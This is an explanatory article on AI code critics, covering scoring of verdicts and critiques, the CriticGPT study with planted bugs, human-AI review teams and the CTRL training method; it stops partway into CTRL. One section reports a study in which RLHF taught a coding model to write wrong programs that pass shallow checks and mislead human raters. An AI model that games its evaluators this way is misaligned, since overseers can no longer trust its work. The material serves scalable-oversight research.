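# Critic models for code: finding bugs versus writing correct programs

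## Code critics, tests and the measures used to compare them

A code critic is a language model that reads a program and points out errors in it. Some critics are general-purpose chat models prompted to review code, and others have extra training for it. Interest in them has grown because language models now write a great deal of software, and a program that looks right can still fail on untested inputs. A skilled person often takes longer to find such failures by reading the code than the model took to write it.

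The older way to check a program is to run it. A programmer picks an input, works out the correct output, and compares that with what the program returns. An input paired with an expected output is a unit test, and language models can write unit tests too. A developer who doubts a program can therefore ask a model to review the code, or to write tests that the developer then runs.

People hope that a model that often writes wrong programs can still tell when a program is wrong. They usually defend this with the general argument that checking is easier than doing, which for code is true of some kinds of checking but doubtful for others. The usual scores also make the comparison between checking and writing code look simpler than it is.

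### What a critic receives and what it returns

At a minimum, a critic receives a task description and a program that attempts the task. It may also get example inputs, the record of a failed test or the surrounding code. It can return a verdict, a critique, a counterexample or a repaired program.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from OpenAI. Problem 56 concerns strings made up of the characters `<` and `>`. The function must return True if every opening bracket has a corresponding closing bracket. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, describe a wrong solution to a task with this wording. It counts the opening brackets, counts the closing brackets, and returns True if the totals agree. In Python that comes to a single line:

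```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    return brackets.count("<") == brackets.count(">")
```

The function gives the right answer on `<`, `<>` and `<<><>>`, but the wrong one on `><`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but puts the closing bracket first.

A *verdict* on this program is a single word, "incorrect". It is the simplest output to ask for and the easiest to get right by luck. It can also be right for a bad reason. A critic that rejected the function for not checking for stray letters would get full credit for its verdict even though it missed the bug.

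A *critique* has to name the flaw. A good one would be attached to the return line and explain that the comparison ignores order, so a string that opens with `>` can pass. A reader can check that explanation against the code. Critiques can also be vague, partly correct, or correct about something trivial, so somebody has to grade them.

A *counterexample* is a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output, here `><`. Running the function on it shows that it returns True, but not what it should return. In this case the task description settles that the answer is False, but for a harder problem the checker needs a reference solution, meaning a program already known to be correct. A counterexample paired with the right answer is a unit test that the program fails.

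A *repaired program* replaces the faulty one. The reference solution in HumanEval reads the string from left to right and keeps a running depth, which goes up by one at each `<` and down by one at each `>`. If the depth falls below zero, the function immediately returns False. Otherwise, it returns True only if the depth is zero after the last character.

On `><` the depth drops to −1 at the first character and the function returns False. A repaired program is the most valuable of the four outputs for a user, but it is rather weak evidence that the critic found the bug, because a model can ignore the program it was given and write a new one from scratch. Gu and colleagues therefore compare a model's success at repairing a function with its success at writing the same function from scratch, and count only the amount by which repair does better as a sign of understanding.

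The bracket function also shows, unexpectedly, that a model able to write a function can fail to recognize a wrong version of it. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, judged the counting program correct on the ground that equal totals mean every opening bracket has a partner. When the researchers asked the same model to write the function, it got the order of the brackets right. This is one example from an old model, so it proves little about models in general.

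### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

The case for critics starts from the fact that a program has to be right on every input to be correct, while a single failing input is enough to prove it wrong. The counting function is easy to prove wrong. It fails on four of the sixteen possible strings of four brackets, so a person typing such strings at random would probably find a failure within a handful of tries.

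Computer scientists have a formal version of the same intuition. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and most researchers believe that some of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, refer to this comparison when they ask whether a model should be able to find flaws in its own work. They acknowledge that a model that could recognize a flaw might have avoided it, but reply that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them.

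The analogy is weaker than it seems, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it cannot show that checking is quick for other problems. Checking that a program is right on all inputs is a different kind of problem from checking that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares how long tasks take to check with how long they take to do. A Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. Some data-processing programs take about as long to check as to write, because the checker has to follow another person's code and confirm that it works. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. Wei rightly adds that preparation can make checking quicker. With a set of tests that covers the problem well, any number of submitted programs can be checked quickly,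 but the difficulty then moves to producing the tests.

The asymmetry works against the checker when it accepts a program, because calling the bracket function correct is a claim about every string of brackets, of any length. Gu and colleagues told their models in the prompt that a correct program "must be correct for all inputs", including hidden test cases. Someone who tries the counting function on a few strings can judge each result correctly and still accept a wrong program. The counting function passes seven of the first eight tests that come with the HumanEval problem, failing only on `><<>`.

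Rice's theorem, from 1951, implies that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it behaves as specified. The theorem does not rule out proving one particular short function correct, and a few lines of argument are enough for the running-depth version. It does point to a practical difficulty for critics, because the writer of a program can pick a design whose correctness is plain, while the critic has to judge whatever code it is given. A human reviewer can avoid this difficulty by sending back code that is too convoluted to follow. If a critic does the same in an experiment and the code happens to work, the researchers will score the rejection as a false alarm.

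A checker that can write a correct program can test another program by writing its own and comparing the two. This works well for bracket strings, but it doesn't show that checking can never be much harder than writing. In general, the checker must still search for a counterexample, an input on which the programs disagree, and the comparison helps only when the checker's own program is right. A model that misreads the task when writing a program will often misread it again when checking one.

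Checking code can mean three different jobs. *Confirming* a bug that somebody else has pointed out is usually easy. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the Saunders paper, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier for him to judge whether a potential bug pointed out by a model is real than to find it himself. *Finding* the bug is harder, and it is the critic's job. *Certifying* that no bugs remain is harder still, because a team can confirm and fix every bug the critic reports and the program may still contain bugs that the critic misses. The general argument for critics is strong for confirming bugs, plausible for finding them and very weak for certifying that none remain.

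Evidence from outside programming does not make up for the missing evidence on code. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could verify a fact before they could produce it. But they distinguish this factual generation-verification gap (the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them) from a computational gap, for problems whose solutions take work to derive, and an aesthetic gap, for matters of taste. Programming belongs mostly with the computational kind, because tracing what a loop does is a different operation from recognizing a name.

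### Scoring writers and critics

The standard score for writing programs is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Researchers often average over many attempts at each problem to get a steadier estimate. In nearly all such work, "solves" means "passes the tests that come with the problem", so weak tests inflate the score.

Evaluating a critic requires at least two measures. *Recall* is the share of real bugs that the critic reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that identify real bugs. A report of a bug that does not exist is a *false alarm*. A critic that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only blatant errors has high precision but poor recall.

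How a critic is scored depends on whether it gives a verdict or a critique. Verdicts are scored by program, so rejecting a wrong program counts towards recall, whatever the reason for the rejection. Critiques are scored by individual complaint, which takes more work. To measure recall, researchers need a list of the bugs that are really there, which they get by inserting bugs on purpose or by collecting ones that programmers have already found. These bugs may not resemble the ones that a model leaves in its own code. To measure precision, somebody has to decide whether each complaint describes a real problem.

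*Best-of-n selection* measures how well a checker chooses among programs. A model writes n programs for each problem, the checker picks one, and the score is the share of problems for which the chosen program is correct. A checker that picks at random scores the same as pass@1, while a perfect checker succeeds whenever at least one of the n programs is correct.

### How the share of wrong programs changes the score

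Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 80% of them correct, and a critic judges each one. The critic catches 70% of the wrong programs and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones. It therefore catches 140 of the 200 wrong programs and misses 60, while raising 80 false alarms on the 800 correct programs and accepting the other 720.

The critic flags 220 programs, of which 140 are wrong, a precision of 64%. It accepts the other 780, of which 720 are correct, or 92%. Its verdict is therefore right on 140 + 720 = 860 of the 1,000 programs, an accuracy of 86%.

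If the writer improves until 95% of its programs are correct and the critic stays the same, only 50 of the 1,000 programs are wrong, and the critic catches 35 of them. It also raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 correct programs. Its precision falls to 27%, because only 35 of the 130 programs it flags are wrong. Its accuracy rises to 89%, but labeling every program "correct" would score 95%.

The table adds a third case, in which half the programs are wrong. Researchers often build test sets this way so that blind guessing scores 50%.

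| Programs that are correct | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 50 | 88% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 140 | 60 | 80 | 64% | 86% | 80% | 92% |
| 95% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% | 89% | 95% | 98% |

The same critic thus has a precision of 88% or of 27% depending on whose programs it reads. Write $w$ for the share of programs that are wrong, $r$ for the critic's recall and $f$ for the share of right programs that it flags. Then

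$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,w}{r\,w + f\,(1-w)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = r\,w + (1-f)(1-w).$$

The critic is more accurate than accepting every program only if $r\,w$ exceeds $f(1-w)$, meaning that it catches more wrong programs than it raises false alarms. Equivalently, its precision must be above one half. This critic breaks even when one program in eight is wrong. If fewer of the writer's programs are wrong, accepting all of them is more accurate.

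The critic can still be useful at 95%. Accuracy gives missed bugs and false alarms equal weight, but in many settings a missed bug does far more harm. Here the critic cuts the number of wrong programs that get through from 50 to 15, but it also flags 95 correct programs for a second look. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a second look takes.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, analyze the same problem for models that judge other models' answers. They recommend averaging two rates: the share of bad items that the judge catches and the share of good items that it lets through. For the critic above, the average is (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80% in every row of the table, because neither rate depends on how many programs are wrong. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 items violate a safety policy. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless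 items, while a second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) and higher precision, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

Balanced accuracy solves the arithmetic problem, but the example assumes that the critic's two rates stay fixed as the writer improves. In practice, a better writer makes fewer blatant mistakes and its remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so the critic's recall is likely to fall as wrong programs become rarer. Saunders and colleagues saw signs of this in text summaries. The share of outputs in which human raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest, and it was harder to write helpful critiques of the stronger models' flawed outputs.

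Comparing a critic's accuracy with a writer's pass@1 doesn't show which skill is stronger, because the two measure different things and guessing earns a different score on each. A model with a pass@1 of 80% may judge its own programs with an accuracy of 86%, but it would score 80% by accepting every program. The gap between the two scores can be more misleading for a worse writer: a model that solves 30% of its problems can score 70% as a judge of its own work by rejecting everything. Guessing earns almost nothing in writing, since a random string of characters almost never solves a programming problem. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of always guessing the likelier answer. The critic above then scores +30 points in the first row of the table, +6 in the second and −6 in the third, so even the corrected score changes with the share of wrong programs.

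### Putting writing and checking on one scale

Best-of-n selection avoids this difficulty because it measures the critic's skill in the same way as the writer's, by the share of problems solved. Suppose the writer produces two programs per problem and the same critic chooses between them. The choice matters only when one program is right and the other is wrong. In that case, with ties broken at random, the critic picks the right program 80% of the time. This figure is the balanced accuracy again, and the match is exact for a critic that gives independent yes-or-no verdicts. With a pass@1 of 80%, two independent attempts and this critic solve 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6% of problems. A perfect checker would reach 96%.

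With a pass@1 of 95%, the same calculation gives 97.9%. The critic therefore still improves the result when it chooses between two programs, even though its accuracy fell below that of approving every program. The calculation assumes that the two programs succeed or fail independently, which favors the critic. If a writer always solves the same four fifths of the problems and never solves the rest, no pair contains one right and one wrong program, and even a perfect critic can't improve the result.

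Saunders and colleagues built their comparison of writing and checking on this idea. Their tasks were not code. The main one asked a model to summarize what a passage had to say on a given topic, and four artificial ones covered adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a set of logical clauses, alphabetizing words and answering reading-comprehension questions. They trained each model jointly on producing answers, on judging whether an answer had flaws and on writing critiques, so that no skill could come from a better-informed model. Then they defined three quantities:

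- G, for generator: the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discriminator: the quality of the answer that the model's own verdict score picks out of n.
- C, for critique: the quality of the answer picked out of n on the strength of the model's critiques, where an answer does badly if a human finds the critique of it valid and severe.

Most results used n = 2. For programs, G would be pass@1, and D and C would be the pass rates after selection. The paper prefers this measure to plain accuracy partly because, as the table above notes, it needs no adjustment for how many answers are bad. The other reason is just as relevant to code: a discriminator can reach a respectable accuracy merely by noticing which questions are hard and predicting failure on those. It can't do this when it has to choose between two answers to the same question.

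D minus G is how much the model gains by judging its own answers. If it is positive, the verdicts carry information about which answer is better. C minus G is the gain from having a person decide with the help of the model's critiques. If D minus C is positive, the model's verdicts separate good answers from bad ones more reliably than its critiques do, which suggests that the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. This last difference matters most to people supervising a model, because a bare "incorrect" from a system they do not fully trust is hard to act on.

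The first two differences were always positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. D minus C was positive for summaries and the logical clauses, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, it stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so scale alone did not narrow the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them.

Two features of the set-up make that last result harder to interpret. First, a human (or, in the artificial tasks, a program with the right answer) discards invalid critiques. A model can therefore gain from a low-confidence critique that happens to be right, which can push D minus C below zero. Second, a discriminator can push D minus C up by using cues that are unrelated to any particular flaw and so give a critique nothing to point out. According to the paper, its discriminator may have recognized the writing style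 of individual human contributors and learned whose summaries tended to be poor.

A separate experiment in the same paper tested whether model-written critiques helped human raters find flaws in summaries. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. When a summary contained a deliberately planted flaw, raters found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summaries' writers accepted 71% of the raters' criticisms as valid with critiques and 73% without, so the additional criticisms were mostly valid. This fits the earlier distinction between finding flaws and confirming them, since the model found some of the flaws and the raters could confirm those without much extra time.

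"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" acknowledges that critique is hard to measure on summaries, because no objective procedure decides whether a summary is flawed. It lists coding tasks among the possible next steps for that reason. A counterexample can confirm a critique of a program without a human judge, provided that the right output is known. When it isn't, a person still has to judge the critique. OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a critic for code that assists human raters, in that setting.

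## CriticGPT: a critic trained to help human raters

ChatGPT and similar assistants owe much of their behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, and an optimization algorithm then adjusts the assistant to produce answers the reward model scores higher. This depends on the raters noticing bad answers. If they miss a bug, the faulty program gets a good rating and training pushes the assistant toward more programs like it.

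Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on competition-style programming problems. They rewarded a small coding model only for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate human raters, who in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to run each program and decide whether it was correct. They approved 14 percentage points more of the trained model's programs than of the original model's, although the trained model solved hardly any more problems. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model failed both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

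The trained model wrote more tangled code, so the students relied more on tests, but its wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote. When the researchers based the reward on the full set of tests instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. Shallow checking therefore caused the damage, and helping raters check more deeply should reduce it.

OpenAI had tried to provide such help a few months earlier with CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family trained to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which uses larger models and RLHF to continue the work of Saunders and colleagues on summaries. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and, without running the program, returns comments attached to quoted passages of the answer.

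One of the published samples shows both what it can catch and how it can waste a reader's time. The task was to open a file at a given path but refuse any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program contained this check, slightly shortened here:

```python
safe_dir = "/safedir"
absolute_file_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError("Access to files outside of '/safedir' is not allowed.")
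```

CriticGPT flagged `startswith` because a user could get around it with a similarly named directory. This is a real security hole, since the program would open `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which also begins with `/safedir`. But in the same critique, CriticGPT criticized the program for opening files only for reading, when nobody had asked for writing, and exaggerated the risk of printing error messages.

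### Collecting critiques of planted bugs

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a procedure that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. A contractor inserted one or more subtle bugs into the code of an answer ChatGPT had written. The contractor also wrote a description of each bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

The contractor then tried the bug on an existing critic. OpenAI asked for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. It did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to spot. The team replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote some bugs to get past ordinary ChatGPT and others to get past an early CriticGPT.

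Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several attributes and on overall quality relative to the others. Independent re-rating showed that contractors tended to overrate their own critiques. Even so, they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or complete than their own.

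OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall quality rankings. It added as many ratings from ordinary ChatGPT training as the available computing power allowed, because training on the mixture made the reward model better at predicting critique ratings. OpenAI then trained the critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm it used for ChatGPT. The critic writes a critique, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes higher-scoring critiques more likely.

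The reward model learned to predict which critiques contractors would rank highly, not to judge directly whether a program works. The rankings reflected the critiques' accuracy because the contractors knew what the bugs were.

### Why planted bugs made the ratings more reliable

Contractors can struggle to choose the best critique of an unaltered ChatGPT answer, although asking them to do so would have been simpler. They may not know enough about a programming library to tell whether an obscure complaint is true. If every critique misses a serious bug, they will probably miss it too and give credit to a critique that deserves none. They may then rank the critiques by style. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so critiques of them are little help in training the critic to find one.

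A rater who has just inserted a bug can check whether each critique mentions it, which is easier than finding an unknown bug. This gives at least one important part of the rating a right answer, though the rater still has to judge any other complaints in the critique.

Agreement between raters supports this reasoning. Contractors agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques on overall quality, they often disagreed if the code was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer, but agreed considerably more often if the code contained a planted bug with a description.

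McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. With the same computing budget, those critics did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that noisier ratings produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 did the grading instead of people, so this result is less certain than the main ones, but the gap was so large that the team didn't pay for a human evaluation.

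When people insert bugs into code, their edits might leave traces that a model can detect without understanding the code. To test for this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size, so the edits probably left no traces that were easy to detect.

Critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the researchers' largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Saunders and colleagues had worried about the opposite case, in which a model can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why. The critics had an advantage over the classifier, though, because a critique can list several suspicions and succeed if one matches the planted bug.

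### Searching for longer critiques

Training made the critic cautious. It raised fewer spurious complaints than ChatGPT but also made fewer comments, and on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search, and it works as follows:

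1. The program appends to the critique the marker that opens a quotation from the code. The critic has to continue by quoting a passage and commenting on it. It does this four times, which gives four candidate critiques.
2. The reward model scores the four candidates, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that marks the end of each surviving critique, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation. It then appends the opening marker again, which forces the critic to add another comment.
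4. The critic continues each survivor in four ways, giving eight new candidates, and the reward model again picks the best two. The search runs for four rounds in total.
5. From all the candidates of all the rounds, the program chooses the one with the highest combined score.

The first round gives four candidates and each of the other three gives eight, for a total of 28. With $n$ continuations, $k$ survivors and $d$ rounds, the count is

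$$n\,[k(d-1)+1] = 4 \times [2 \times 3 + 1] = 28.$$

The combined score in the last step is

$$S = R + \lambda h,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages with comments, and $\lambda$ is a number that the developers set, called the length modifier. The length term affects only this last choice. During the earlier rounds, the reward model's score alone decides which candidates survive.

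Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a reward score of 0.7. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The choice flips at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the three extra comments contain one real bug and two false alarms, the higher setting finds one more bug but gives the reader two false alarms to check.

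McAleese and colleagues used four search settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. Their CriticGPT results use the four-comment setting unless otherwise noted. Across the settings, more complete critiques also contained more spurious complaints. Developers can choose a balance between the two by changing the setting, without retraining the critic. The researchers say they don't know which balance would be best for raters, because finding out would require collecting ratings and training a separate assistant at every setting, which they considered too expensive.

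The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more complete, but it couldn't make them as precise as CriticGPT's. The search can only choose among comments that the critic writes, and ChatGPT wrote more spurious ones.

### How OpenAI tested the critic

Almost all the test programs came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. An answer qualified if at least half its lines were Python, and the researchers kept only its largest block of code. They tested on two sets of bugs.

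*Inserted bugs* came from the tampering procedure, and the researchers kept them out of training. *Detected bugs* were ChatGPT's own mistakes. An earlier rater had given each of the faulty answers a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Detected bugs are more natural, but they were less severe on average and easier for people to find.

How the bugs in each set were collected affects any comparison between critics and people. A person has already caught every detected bug, which favors the human reviewers. Some critic has usually missed an inserted bug at least once, which works against the critics, although CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind. Neither set can include natural bugs that the earlier rater overlooked, which are the ones where a critic would be most useful.

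Contractors judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They saw four critiques of the same program side by side, with a description of the known bug, and never rated their own critiques. For each critique, they recorded whether it mentioned the known bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained a nitpick (a complaint too trivial to be useful) or contained a fake problem. They also rated how concise it was and how good it was overall. Mentioning the known bug and missing no severe problem correspond roughly to recall, while nitpicks and fake problems reduce precision.

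Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per program, and declined only 4% of the tasks. They could run the code and look up documentation, so they had more information than CriticGPT, which saw only the question and the answer.

### What the critic caught

Contractors preferred the models' critiques of inserted bugs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write a critique, caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did, and CriticGPT caught even more.

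McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why the reviewers did so badly. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the libraries a program used, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers write that some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to the reviewers OpenAI employed, not to expert programmers in general.

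The team also estimated that to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT, ChatGPT would need about 30 times more computation in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They trained critics of several sizes, plotted how often each missed the inserted bug, and extended the trend for ordinary ChatGPT. The estimate excludes the search procedure. It is a rough extrapolation based on the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on, so it is weak evidence about other bugs.

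Preferences were less one-sided on detected bugs. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model critiques to human critiques 63% of the time in this test. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced the work, gives the same figure for how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. The paper's appendix shows that both are correct, because the two comparisons gave almost the same result.

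| Comparison on detected bugs | How often contractors preferred the former | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

A tie counts as half a win. The intervals cover roughly one standard error on each side, which is narrower than the usual 95% interval, but all three rates are still clearly above 50%.

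These percentages measure which critiques raters preferred, not the share of bugs caught. A rater may prefer a critique because it is clearer or contains fewer nitpicks, and in its post OpenAI attributes the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and false alarms. In the post's statement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", the 60% is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, although the wording suggests a test of accuracy.

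The production version of ChatGPT had more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers trained a weaker ChatGPT on a similar budget for a fairer comparison. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall on detected bugs than this weaker version. The benefit of the training data therefore carried over to natural errors, but only partly, because the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

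### Answers that raters had called flawless

The researchers also tested whether CriticGPT could find mistakes that human raters had missed. They ran it, without the search, on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

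The critic thus led people to hundreds of probable errors in data that OpenAI was using for training. But the four-to-one ratio doesn't show how much a critique helps someone reading a given answer. Contractors with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which may have been worse than average. A convincing false alarm could also have persuaded some of them to lower a rating, since their own judgment was the only check on whether the problem was real.

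In the other 76% of flagged cases, the contractor found no problem serious enough to change the rating much. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that precision falls when errors are rare.

### People and critics working together

To test teams of humans and CriticGPT, the researchers gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They mostly filtered the comments, keeping some unchanged and deleting others, and less often edited them or added new ones.

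On detected bugs, teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. The teams' critiques contained fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted people. No setting of the search gave CriticGPT alone as good a combination of completeness and precision.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, summarize the study as showing that CriticGPT outperformed individual people but couldn't help the human-AI team exceed the model's own performance. That is fair for the completeness of critiques, and contractors' overall preferences are consistent with it, since they preferred the team's critiques to an unaided person's slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's. But the summary omits the reduction in false alarms, which matters to anyone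 who has to act on the critiques.

A controlled experiment outside OpenAI found less benefit. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, mostly problems with documentation or structure, with a minority of functional bugs. They asked each developer to review one program from scratch, one starting from a review that ChatGPT had written with GPT-4 after a simple prompt, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue.

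The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised, but they reported a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without its review. Starting from the review added mainly low-severity comments and saved no time, because the developers had to check each comment against the code. It also narrowed their attention. Reviews that started from ChatGPT's mostly stayed close to the lines it had flagged and covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch.

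The two studies are compatible if a critic's value depends on how much better it is than the person using it. CriticGPT found far more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors did. The ChatGPT reviews contained on average only 42% of the planted issues, so developers who could find about half on their own had little to gain from them. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has written one, so that it would not influence the developer's search.

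Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the form of the help matters too. Their raters fact-checked sentences written by a language model, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web, and the tests covered the cases in which the assistant was unsure. When raters saw the assistant's reasoning and judgment, they were more accurate than unaided raters if the assistant was right and less accurate if it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quoted evidence, they were still more accurate than unaided raters if it was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate if it was wrong.

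The researchers then let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to human raters, along with this evidence. The combination reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the fuller form of help made them less accurate.

These numbers come from fact-checking, so they don't transfer to code review, but the distinction between conclusions and evidence probably does. A CriticGPT comment gives a conclusion and an argument for it. This kind of help misled Jain's raters when it was wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing CriticGPT's false alarms.

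### What the study did not measure

McAleese and colleagues list several limits. The programs were short, typically a few hundred tokens (word fragments), and the critic couldn't look through the other files of a larger project. The planted bugs differed from the errors that models make on their own. Each comment referred to one passage, so the study didn't cover bugs spread across distant parts of a program. Although CriticGPT raised fewer nitpicks and false alarms than ChatGPT, the researchers say the rate was "still quite high". OpenAI planned to build similar critics into its rating process, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT itself was unsuitable for deployment.

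The most important missing test is whether ratings made with the critic's help produce a better assistant, which was the project's purpose. OpenAI didn't train one assistant on those ratings and another on ratings made without the critic. The team assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but also gave a reason why it might not. A critic can introduce errors of its own, and if it makes the same mistake every time, training could teach that mistake to the assistant.

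Every program in both bug sets also had a known bug, so contractors counted false alarms only on programs that were actually wrong. It remains unknown how often CriticGPT would object to a correct program, and a developer whose programs mostly work would need to know this to decide whether to use it.

The study also does not show that models find bugs better than they write correct programs. It compares critics with human reviewers, and does not report how often the same model would write a correct program for the same tasks in one attempt (pass@1). The result on inserted bugs is especially weak evidence on this question, because people wrote those bugs. The detected bugs are more relevant, since ChatGPT wrote them and a related model could often point them out, but they include only errors that a person had noticed.

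One experiment in the appendix did use correctness as the standard. The researchers collected hard competition problems and, for each one, a ChatGPT solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search procedure, didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect the comparison was lopsided because they had sampled many solutions to each problem to get one that passed, while the critic had a single attempt at each critique.

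## Critics trained on whether the revised program passes its tests

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human ratings, which required contractors to plant bugs and compare critiques. Using test results as the reward is cheaper because nobody has to grade the critiques. A second model reads the critique and revises the program, and the critic gets a reward if the revision passes the problem's tests. The reward therefore also depends on how well the second model follows advice and on how good the tests are.

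Of the three systems described here, only CTRL rewards its critic solely on whether the revised program passes its tests. Critique-Coder rewards verdicts that agree with the tests, to find out whether practice at judging programs makes a model better at writing them. ExecuCritic trains a critic to predict test results and uses those predictions to train a coder.

### CTRL: rewarding critiques that lead to working programs

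In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CTRL from two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. One copy, the generator, writes and revises programs, and its weights stay fixed. The other, the critic, reads a problem and a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict without running anything. The training set has 18,820 competitive-programming problems with tests.

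Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers ran each program and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If the program passed some tests, the hint included a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. If it failed them all, the hint was to ask for a fresh start. The critic wrote critiques using these hints, and the researchers then trained it to produce the same critiques without the hints.

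This stage improved the critic's verdicts but not the revisions. The verdicts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 (averaged over correct and incorrect programs). The generator's pass rate after revision was 8.36%, the same as with an untrained critic, because the critiques led it to break almost as many programs as it fixed.

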